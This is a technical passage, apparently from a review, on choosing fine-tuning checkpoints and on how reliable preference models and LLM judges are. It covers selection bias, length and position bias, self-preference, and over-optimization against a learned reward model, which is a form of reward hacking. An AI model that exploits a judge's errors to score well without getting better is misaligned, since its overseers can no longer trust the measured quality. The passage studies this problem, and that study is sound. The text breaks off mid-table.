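A separate analysis measured how much a developer would overstate the gain by selecting and testing checkpoints on the same questions. The team split the evaluation questions of 75 runs in half 200 times, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on each half. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used for selection and by 0.05 on the other. Nearly all of the apparent gain was selection bias, even though each half contained at least 250 questions.

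Selecting by agreement between checkpoints led to less bias. The selected checkpoint led by 0.28 points on the selection half and trailed by 0.03 on the other. This method doesn't use the correct answers, so it cannot directly favour a checkpoint that happened to get more of them right.

The split-half test in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* found almost no bias. The average success rate on the held-out prompts was within 0.003 of the published figure in every setting. But if the same checkpoint wins nearly every split, the two figures will be close anyway, because a checkpoint's average over many random halves is close to its score on the full set. The result indicates that the choice of checkpoint is stable, as expected when one is clearly ahead. The mathematics checkpoints had closer scores, and luck had more influence on which one won.

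### The final checkpoint as the baseline

In the mathematics runs, selecting checkpoints by accuracy gave better results than selecting them by loss, but only matched the last checkpoint. A paper that compares its selection rule only with validation loss could report such a result as an improvement, even though a developer would have done equally well without any selection.

The formula for the true gain measures improvement over an average checkpoint, but the last checkpoint is often better than average and so harder to beat. Suppose selection gains 1.8 points over the average but the last checkpoint is already 1.5 points above it. The developer then has to generate and score all the answers for a gain of only 0.3 points. With a small selection set, the chosen checkpoint may even be worse than the last. Chang and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on only 32 mathematics examples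 gave a checkpoint 0.31 points worse than the last, though the interval for this difference also includes zero.

The gain over the last checkpoint was still increasing at the largest selection sets tested. With 32, 64, 128 and 256 mathematics examples and then the full set, it was −0.31, −0.26, −0.17, −0.07 and +0.01 points. In 12 of the runs on school mathematics problems, a new selection set of 1,024 questions raised it to +0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34. There may be a small real gain, but confirming it would take more runs.

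Averages can also hide cases where selection is worthwhile. Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did better than taking the last one in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and worse in the other 10. That split looks like chance, but it could include a few real gains. Selection should help most when a run deteriorates before it ends. O'Neill and colleagues found a large drop in instruction-following between separate runs of two and eight epochs. A drop of that size within a single run would be obvious even with 100 prompts.

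A developer can therefore treat the last checkpoint as the default and require strong evidence before replacing it. Hu and Tang give a threshold for decisions of this kind. Suppose earlier runs suggest that the alternative checkpoint is on average *d* points worse than the last, that the true difference varies around this average with standard deviation *t*, and that the measured difference has a standard error of *e*. If both are normally distributed, the alternative is the better bet only when its measured lead exceeds

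$$d\,\frac{e^2}{t^2}$$

With *d* = 0.5, *t* = 1 and *e* = 2, the alternative needs a measured lead of more than two points. Halving the standard error, which takes four times as many prompts, lowers the threshold to half a point. The formula applies to one alternative chosen in advance. The best of several needs a further correction because choosing the highest measured score tends to inflate its lead. The threshold is also reliable only if the estimates of *d* and *t* are good. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a rule of this kind did no better over many rounds than accepting every measured improvement.

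### Evidence with a learned judge

Chang and colleagues did not test a preference model, and there seems to be no comparable study that did. The calculations above apply to any kind of score, but *t* and *r* could be quite different for open-ended answers than for the short answers in their tasks.

In the closest experiment with a learned judge, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the original model and checkpoints from steps 10, 50 and 250 of three reinforcement-learning runs. An LLM judge graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers used 64 prompts for selection and another 64 for testing. They made 72 selections with different sampling methods and numbers of answers. In 71 of them, they chose the checkpoint that did best on the test prompts, where they sampled 64 answers per prompt from each model. In the other, the chosen checkpoint scored an estimated 0.15 points below the best one.

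This success rate is weak evidence of how well a judge can choose between neighbouring SFT checkpoints. The researchers had only a few candidates, from widely separated stages of training, and all 72 selections came from the same three runs. The final checkpoints scored 0.32 to 0.35 points higher than the original model. In a run saved every 25 steps, most neighbouring checkpoints would probably differ by much less. The same judge graded both the selection and test answers, and no people rated them, so the experiment shows that the judge's choices were repeatable on new prompts but not that people would have agreed with them.

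## Tests of preference models and language-model judges

Whether people would agree with a judge's choice of checkpoint depends on how often the judge is wrong and on which checkpoints its mistakes favour. Most tests measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers, but choosing a checkpoint requires ranking the checkpoints correctly by averages over hundreds of answers.

### Agreement with people

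Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained preference models on the comparisons of four groups, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out.

These figures look low, but the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Suppose each labeler independently matches the majority view on a share $p$ of pairs. Two labelers agree when both match it or both miss it, so

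$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. If a preference model matches the majority view on a share $q$ of pairs, it agrees with a single labeler on $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$ of them. Setting this to 0.724 gives $q \approx 0.83$. On these assumptions, the preference model was about as close to the majority view as one labeler was. For the group left out, the same calculation gives 0.79.

The calculation is rough because real disagreements aren't independent. Some pairs are so close that everyone is guessing, and a preference model can learn habits that the labelers share.

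Accuracy also depends on how different the two answers are. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each problem from the same model and paired right answers with wrong ones. The best preference model picked the right answer in 69% of pairs on average, but in only 59% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On short programming tasks, two of the preference models scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Neighbouring checkpoints also produce similar answers, so a judge's accuracy on them may be closer to these figures than to its accuracy on answers from very different models.

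### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose checkpoint A's answer is truly better on a share $w$ of prompts, and a judge is right with probability $a$ regardless of which checkpoint is better. Its measured win rate for A is

$$aw + (1-a)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a$ = 0.75, the judge halves every lead, so a true win rate of 56% appears as 53%. The order of the checkpoints stays the same, but detecting the difference takes more prompts.

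| Judge's accuracy | Measured win rate when the true one is 56% | Prompts for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.0% | 280 |
| 90% | 54.8% | 430 |
| 75% | 53.0% | 1,100 |
| 65% | 51.8% | 3,100 |

There is good evidence that judges' errors average out when the models differ widely. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The 18 most accurate judges they list, including preference models and LLM judges, agreed with people on only 63 to 69% of single comparisons, but their rankings of the 20 models had Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.97 with people's ranking. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where LLM judges ranked models more consistently than they judged individual answers.

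*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that judges that were accurate on single comparisons did not always rank models well. The judge's prompt also matters. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 67.3% of the Arena votes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. With another, its agreement was only two points lower, but the correlation fell to 0.85.

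### Errors that favour one checkpoint

The calculation above assumes that the judge's mistakes are equally likely to help either checkpoint. Suppose instead that A truly wins on 52% of prompts, but B writes longer answers and the judge rewards the extra length with 0.4 in log-odds. The log-odds of 52% are 0.08, so the judge's win rate for A is

$$\sigma(0.08 - 0.4) = \sigma(-0.32) \approx 42\%$$

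This figure stays at 42% however many prompts the developer uses, so more prompts only make the wrong choice more likely. A has about a 5% chance of coming out ahead by luck with 100 prompts, and less than a 0.1% chance with 400.

A bias changes which checkpoint is chosen only if it affects the checkpoints differently. If every checkpoint writes answers of the same length, a judge that rewards length raises all their scores equally. Before trusting a ranking, a developer can check whether length, formatting or tone changes during the training run.

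Even a judge that treats all checkpoints alike can get their order wrong if it uses more than two grades. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this consistency is enough to identify the ranking with two grades, but not with three or more. Suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3 points, and the judge's average grades for them are 1.0, 2.8 and 3.0, because it can barely tell 2-point answers from 3-point ones. Checkpoint A always writes 2-point answers. Checkpoint B writes 3-point answers 60% of the time and 1-point answers otherwise. B's true average is higher, at 2.2 against 2.0, but the judge gives A an average of 2.8 and B 2.2.

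### Length and style

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned two Mistral models on 1,000 examples each from the Alpaca dataset, after GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten all the answers. One model used the examples that originally had the longest answers, and the other used a random selection. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training examples | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
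| 1,000 with the longest answers | 35.2% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 20.9% | 23.5% |

Adjusting for length reverses the order, although both columns use the same verdicts. The raw win rate rewards padding, but the adjusted one may penalize useful detail, since better answers are sometimes longer.

Length had a large effect in the 15-epoch chat run too. On the selection prompts, the checkpoint from epoch 11 had a raw win rate of 82.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 52.8%. It ranked highest on both measures, so controlling for length reduced the apparent improvement but did not change which checkpoint was chosen.

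The same team also made a model write shorter answers by replacing 20% of its training answers with single paragraphs. On AlpacaEval, the average answer fell from 2,817 to 1,746 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.6% to 23.9%. Either the shorter answers left out something valuable or the length adjustment did not fully remove the judge's preference for longer answers. With the team's later dataset, the same change lowered the length-controlled win rate from 36.2% to 31.6%. But it slightly raised the score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, from 7.20 to 7.32. Someone choosing between these last two models would therefore have picked a different one depending on the benchmark, even though the benchmarks use closely related judges.

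Length is a poor sign of correctness. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that scores answers by length alone. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one in 46% of all pairs and in only 31% of programming pairs. A judge that rewards length can therefore favour worse code.

Style also affects people's votes. When Frick and colleagues used style-adjusted Arena scores, accuracy on human votes predicted slightly less well which preference models had produced better chat models. Accuracy on checkable problems predicted this as well as before. A preference model trained on human votes thus probably learns, in part, to score certain kinds of presentation higher. Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants from the checkpoint.

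Judges don't always favour longer answers. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, warns that judge prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure favour models such as OpenAI's o3. Across its tasks, the Spearman correlation between LLM judges' rankings and those of human panels was typically no higher than 0.35, and changing the judge often changed the order of the models. The study concludes that such judges should not be used to select or rank models. That is reasonable for marketing, where quality is largely a matter of taste, but the high correlations on Arena votes suggest that it does not apply to every task.

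### Order of presentation

When an LLM judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. The usual test is to swap the answers and ask again. The judge's position flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes after the swap.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this rate for 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Most judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, and three had flip rates at least 2.4 times their MT-Bench rates. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent on JudgeBench, with flip rates about 0.6 times their MT-Bench rates. The ranking of judges by agreement with the reference verdicts also differed between benchmarks. A low flip rate on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be consistent on close pairs, which are mostly what neighbouring checkpoints produce.

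Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but on 20% of prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If checkpoint A's answer always comes first, A wins those prompts and half of the rest, for a win rate of 60%. Showing the answers in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie brings A's win rate to 50%. This doubles the number of judgments, and the tied prompts don't show which checkpoint is better.

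Comparing every checkpoint with the same reference answer in the same position reduces the effect of the judge's position bias, since all the checkpoints get the same advantage. But prompts on which position decides the verdict don't help distinguish the checkpoints, so real differences between them look smaller. Preference models score one answer at a time, so they don't have this bias.

### The judge's own outputs and those of its students

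A judge may favour its own answers, or those of a model trained on them, because they are better or because they resemble its own style.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a design that separates the two explanations. Three strong language models, the teachers, each answer the same prompts, and their answers form three training sets. The researchers fine-tune a student model on each set, starting from pretrained models so that no earlier instruction tuning interferes. All three teachers then judge the students against each other. Suppose teacher A gives its own student a win rate of 58% against teacher B's student, while B gives the same student 48%. Both judged the same two students, so a difference in quality can't explain the ten-point gap.

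Kaur and colleagues carried out part of such a test. Because GPT-4-Turbo was both teacher and judge, they repeated the AlpacaEval evaluation with Claude 3 Opus as judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates. The first three rows are for Mistral models trained on GPT-4-Turbo's answers.

| Model | Judged by GPT-4-Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-SkillMix-D, 1,000 examples | 27.5% | 38.5% |
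| Instruct-SkillMix-D, 2,000 examples | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Instruct-SkillMix-D, 4,000 examples | 29.8% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 14.7% | 17.9% |

When the judge was switched from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude, GPT-4-Turbo's students gained an average of 10.7 points and the other three models gained 4.3. If GPT-4-Turbo favoured its students, the switch should have lowered their scores relative to the other models, so this is evidence against strong favouritism. However, GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the reference answers that the students were compared with, so a preference for its own text could have helped those answers just as much.

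For checkpoint selection, the order within the first three rows matters more. Both judges placed the two weakest models far below the rest, but GPT-4-Turbo ranked the model trained on 2,000 examples first among the students, and Claude ranked it last. The judges disagreed about these small differences, and checkpoints late in a run differ by even less.

Kaur and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher. With 1,000 examples and GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude's student had a length-controlled win rate of 25.5%, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4-Turbo's student. The method still worked with Claude, because its student beat models (19.1% and 19.8%) trained on other datasets for which Claude had also written the answers. But it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap is due to the judge, because Claude's data may have been worse. When the team read both datasets, they found Claude's examples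 slightly less illustrative. Separating these explanations would take a second judge for both students, and the paper doesn't report Claude's scores for its own student. Its conclusion that these tests rule out bias from a shared model family is therefore too strong.

Other evidence suggests that a judge's bias toward its own model family can be small. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 1,300 answers from 0 to 3. Their rankings of the models had Spearman correlations of at least 0.847, and no judge's bias toward its own family exceeded 0.12 points. A bias that small would not change the order of clearly different models, but it could change the order of two close ones.

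All checkpoints from one run have the same teacher, so a preference for that teacher's students would not change the checkpoints' ranking if it were constant. It would matter only if later checkpoints imitated the teacher more closely, as may have happened in the 15-epoch chat run.

### Preference models judged by their results

A more demanding test of a preference model is to train a language model with it and have people judge the result. Frick and colleagues did this with nine preference models. For each of 8,000 prompts, every preference model scored the same 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced nine chat models that differed only in the preference model used to choose the pairs. The team put them on Chatbot Arena for six days with three unaltered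 Llama models and collected 12,190 votes.

The best of the nine scored 1,216 on the site's rating scale and the worst 1,172, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. A larger preference model did not always lead to a higher rating. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter preference model led to a rating of 1,204 and the 20-billion-parameter one to 1,173.

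The team then checked which tests would have predicted these ratings. Accuracy on individual human votes predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. A preference model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompts was more informative than its average accuracy, probably because training can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, the established benchmark for preference models, correlated negatively with the ratings. The accuracy of a preference model's ranking of the 20 Arena models barely predicted the ratings.

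Nine preference models are a small sample for such conclusions. A correlation of 0.77 across nine models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many metrics, so the highest correlation probably overstates how well that metric works.

The ranking test may have failed because it compared 20 different models, many of them easy to tell apart, while DPO used each preference model to compare answers from a single model. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is more like the DPO task. A developer choosing a preference model for this purpose should probably give more weight to its accuracy on similar answers than to its ranking of well-known chat models. None of these tests had a preference model rank neighbouring SFT checkpoints.

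### Scores compared across prompts

RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test whether a preference model orders answers to the same prompt correctly. Some uses also require scores to be comparable across prompts. Suppose two answers to a legal question deserve 2 and 1 points, and two recipes deserve 4 and 3. A preference model that adds 4 points to every legal answer still orders both pairs correctly. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers for training will keep the legal ones, which are the worst of the four.

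Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this effect by having preference models select the top 30% of answers from a large pool and checking how people had rated the selection. They trained small preference models to predict ratings. If $r_j$ is the score of answer $j$, $h_j$ its rating and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ the error, the average squared error over the $n$ answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

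$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

The first part covers differences between answers to the same prompt, and the second covers the average level for that prompt. The researchers trained some models on both parts and others on the first part alone. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained on the first part alone ordered more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

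The researchers also changed the scores of existing preference models without changing the order of answers to any prompt. They generated extra answers to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those extra answers from the scores of the original ones. This lowered the ratings of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main preference models. The original scores contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, and the subtraction removed some of it.

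Both results matter for checkpoint selection only when a rule scores different checkpoints on different prompts, as does the one that reuses rewards from the hardest recent training samples. They also mean that the best preference model for filtering SFT data may not be the best for choosing the checkpoint afterwards.

### Languages other than English

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained LLM judges on data in six languages and compared them with existing judges. The table gives accuracy on three sets of answer pairs. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages, and MM-Eval consists mostly of text by native speakers. For the last column, which covers French, Chinese and Hindi, each judge picked the best of 30 answers by a small model, and another language model compared these picks with the small model's ordinary answers.

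| Judge | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Win rate of its picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 72% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 82% | 81% | 68% | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 80% | 80% | 77% | 64.4% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 77% | 78% | 70% | 66.4% |
| Hercule 7B | 68% | 65% | 49% | 64.9% |

GPT-4o did equally well on English and translated text but much worse on MM-Eval, partly because of the language and partly because MM-Eval also contains harder kinds of question, such as spotting answers that wrongly mix two languages. If the errors are random, a judge with 72% accuracy needs about 2.7 times as many prompts as one with 86% accuracy to detect the same difference. A developer who tests a judge only on English or translated text could therefore make the selection set far too small.

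The last column doesn't follow the pattern of the others. Hercule scored no better than chance on MM-Eval, but its picks in the practical test were among the best. One possible reason is that the judges compared two answers in the accuracy tests but graded each answer separately in the practical test. A language model also gave the final verdicts, and its preferences may have matched those of some judges better than others.

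M-Prometheus trained its final judges on examples that Claude wrote directly in each language. It did not use translations or data written by native speakers, which is expensive. In a comparison with three languages, the directly written examples gave better results than translated ones on MM-Eval (65% against 63%) and in the practical test (68.7% against 66.5%).

### Choosing the preference model

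Developers also have to select a checkpoint of the preference model itself. For example, researchers at NVIDIA trained a preference model to distinguish good edits of an answer from bad edits and from answers left unchanged (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). They trained it for one epoch of 94 steps, saved it every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint from step 80, which had the lowest validation loss. This model judges edits rather than general quality, but developers can select a checkpoint of a general preference model in the same way.

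Validation loss is a more natural choice for preference models than for SFT, because it measures how well the model predicts which answer people prefer. Overconfidence can still distort it, as in SFT. Suppose preference model A orders 70% of pairs correctly and B orders 75% correctly, and the two scores in every pair differ by 1 under A and by 3 under B. A has the lower loss, at 0.61 against 0.80, because B is too confident when it is wrong. Dividing all of B's scores by three would lower its loss to 0.56 without changing which checkpoint it ranks first. B is therefore better for choosing checkpoints, and a developer should compare preference models by accuracy or rescale their scores before comparing losses.

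Preference models can also overfit quickly. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, their model overfit in a single pass because each answer appeared in several comparisons. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for one prompt together.

Training the same preference model twice can produce noticeably different rankings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small models with the same settings, two versions ranked 15 to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt differently. Many of these differences should average out over a large selection set, but when two checkpoints are close, the preference model's random seed may determine which one the developer keeps.

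## Experiments on optimizing against a learned judge

Most of the tests so far measured judges on answers that had not been optimized, through selection or training, to score well with them. Optimization makes a judge's errors more harmful because it favors the answers the judge overrates. Choosing one checkpoint is a mild form of optimization, but it can do substantial harm if the same judge also supplied the training reward.

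### People's ratings of optimized summaries

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts tested how far a preference model can be trusted. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a series of models by reinforcement learning against one preference model. They varied the strength of the optimization through a penalty in the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

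Here $x$ is a post, $y$ is a summary, and $r$ is the preference model's score. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model it started from, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is small, training can move the model far from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ to raise the score.

Labelers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization against the preference model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the preference model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. The experiment used an early version of the preference model, so the decline might have come later with the final version.

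The team also tried ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They generated many summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the preference models.

ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from models trained with human feedback. On pairs from the feedback-trained models, log-probability under the SFT model did no better than chance, while the preference models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. A metric that works on early or weak checkpoints therefore may not work on better ones.

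### A large preference model in place of people

Tracing such curves in detail with human ratings would be too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaces human raters with the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized answers against a small model and tracked the gold score.

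They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized model $\pi$ from the initial model $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Divergence is measured in nats. A divergence of 2.3 nats means that the optimized model typically gives its own answers about ten times the probability that the initial model gives them.

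The simpler of the two methods, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the weights alone. The initial model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the small preference model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence then depends only on *n*:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its divergence has to be measured during training. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold scores fitted these two curves:

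$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the initial model. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes the loss that builds up as optimization continues. Their values differ by method and depend on the size and training data of the small preference model. The second curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

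Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. The table shows the best-of-*n* curve for illustrative values, $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (*n*) | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
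| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. This supports the formula more strongly than a good fit to the original data would.

The curves show averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much more erratic. For example, one question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The initial model's best answer out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, a 12-million-parameter preference model picked one about a tornado. The preference model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the preference model picked a pothole, which had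 a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

### What moves the peak

Larger preference models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. Training on four times as many comparisons also brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons brought none. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size were barely better than chance.

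The size of the optimized model had little effect on where the peak occurred. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

In this setup, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the run early. Choosing an earlier checkpoint is therefore a remedy for over-optimization. However, the developer needs a judgment from outside the small preference model to find the right checkpoint, because that model's own score does not peak there.

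Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the downturn mainly to answers that no longer resemble the preference model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise can't explain the downturn, because if a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Such noise only reduces the expected gain to $r^2$ times the apparent one, the same fraction as in the earlier calculation for limited sets of prompts.

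SFT checkpoints usually produce answers similar to those developers train preference models on, so noise should be the more common of the two problems. Noise makes selection less useful but not harmful on average.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it makes mistakes. The small models learned from its labels and have the same architecture, so the experiments can't detect errors that all the models share. Stiennon's human ratings offer some reassurance because they rise and fall in the same way.

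Recent work builds on this general pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons without finding a formula for its effect. Earlier research mostly took the preference model as given and did not examine how much divergence its training data can support. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, so leaving out the separate preference model doesn't remove the problem.

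The 2026 paper also defines over-optimization more strictly. It counts only the stage at which true quality falls as the score rises, whereas the 2022 paper measures the whole gap between the score and true quality. Under the stricter definition, a checkpoint whose score overstates its quality is not over-optimized unless its quality has begun to fall.

### How much pressure one choice applies

Best-of-16 sampling on 500 prompts involves 500 separate choices, each of which could exploit an error by the judge. Choosing among 16 checkpoints involves only one choice, and the developer has to take all of that checkpoint's answers together, good and bad.

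The natural comparison is with choosing a checkpoint at random. Let $\bar\pi$ be the resulting mixture of the *K* checkpoints and $\pi_c$ the one that the developer chooses. The mixture gives any set of answers at least $1/K$ of the probability that $\pi_c$ gives it, so

$$\ln\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\bar\pi(y)} \le \ln K$$

where $y$ can stand for the answers to all the prompts at once. For 16 checkpoints the limit is 2.8 nats in total. Best-of-16 sampling reaches 1.8 nats on every prompt, or about 920 over 500 prompts.

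The same number limits how much the choice can depend on errors in the scores. A choice with *K* possible outcomes conveys at most $\ln K$ nats of information about those errors. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, a choice that conveys *I* nats about them can inflate the winner's score by at most $s\sqrt{2I}$ on average. Setting $I = \ln K$ gives $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$, the upper limit on selection bias derived earlier.

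Comparisons with the published curves need some caution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same effect, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. SFT can also move a checkpoint far from the pretrained model without training it to score higher with the preference model. The distance between SFT checkpoints is therefore weak evidence about over-optimization, unless the same preference model filtered the SFT data.

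### Biases that the limit does not cover

The limit applies to errors that vary by chance with the selection prompts, not to a consistent bias in the judge, such as rewarding a warm tone. Like the preference for length described earlier, such a bias affects the choice when some checkpoints show more of the trait than others.

With 16 checkpoints and a random error of 0.05 in each score, chance inflates the winner's score by at most 0.12 on average. If the judge's bias toward warmth adds 0.3 to the warmest checkpoint's score, that checkpoint can outscore one that is 0.2 better. Using four times as many prompts would halve the inflation from chance but would not reduce the bias. The bias can lead a developer to pick the wrong checkpoint even from only two, a choice that conveys at most 0.7 nats, because it is already in the scores and does not depend on chance.

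The $\ln K$ argument supports only the claim that choosing once among a few SFT checkpoints is unlikely to uncover strange answers that the judge overrates, which a search through 60,000 samples might find. The choice can still favour whichever checkpoint best fits the judge's usual preferences.

### When the judge also supplied the training reward

In reinforcement learning, every update pushes the model towards higher scores, so checkpoints from the same run differ in how far they have exploited the judge's errors. In the 2022 experiments, divergence grew throughout training, so a run's checkpoints lie along the fitted curve in training order.

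The next table shows five checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning curve with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4. The preference model's own score is assumed to rise in proportion to *d*, which is roughly what the researchers observed at large divergences.

| Checkpoint | *d* | Preference model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1.35 |
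| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0.07 |

The preference model picks the fifth checkpoint, which is by far the worst. This choice conveys at most 1.6 nats of information, but training had already made the checkpoint worse. New prompts wouldn't help, since the fifth checkpoint would score highest on those too. Several published selection rules nevertheless reuse the training reward, and their developers differed in what else they checked.

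#### PragReST

The judge in *PragReST* was an untuned copy of the project's starting model. It accepted or rejected answers during both training and selection. Two of the authors labeled 100 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 80. They used this check to set the judge's threshold before the main experiments, so it is probably weak evidence of how the judge handles answers from models trained to satisfy it.

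The final tests are better evidence. Three of the four benchmarks have fixed correct answers. In three independent runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning changed average accuracy on them by +1.4, +0.9 and −0.3 percentage points compared with the SFT model. On the fourth, which has open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's in 54% of the comparisons it decided. These results show no sign of serious over-optimization. They don't show whether the selected checkpoint is better than the last one, because the paper doesn't compare the two.

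#### Selection by the training preference model

In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) come closest to selecting checkpoints with a preference model in the usual sense. They trained models for use with best-of-*n* sampling and used one preference model for the training reward, checkpoint selection and the main evaluation. Every 25 steps, they sampled 32 answers from the checkpoint for each of 128 validation prompts and averaged the ten highest scores per prompt. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average across all prompts.

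For the baseline, a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, this rule picked step 100 of 450. The paper also reports the final step to check its comparison of training methods. Both checkpoints answered the same 500 held-out prompts. The table gives the average score of the best answer out of *N*, according to the same preference model.

| *N* | Step 100 (selected) | Step 450 (last) |
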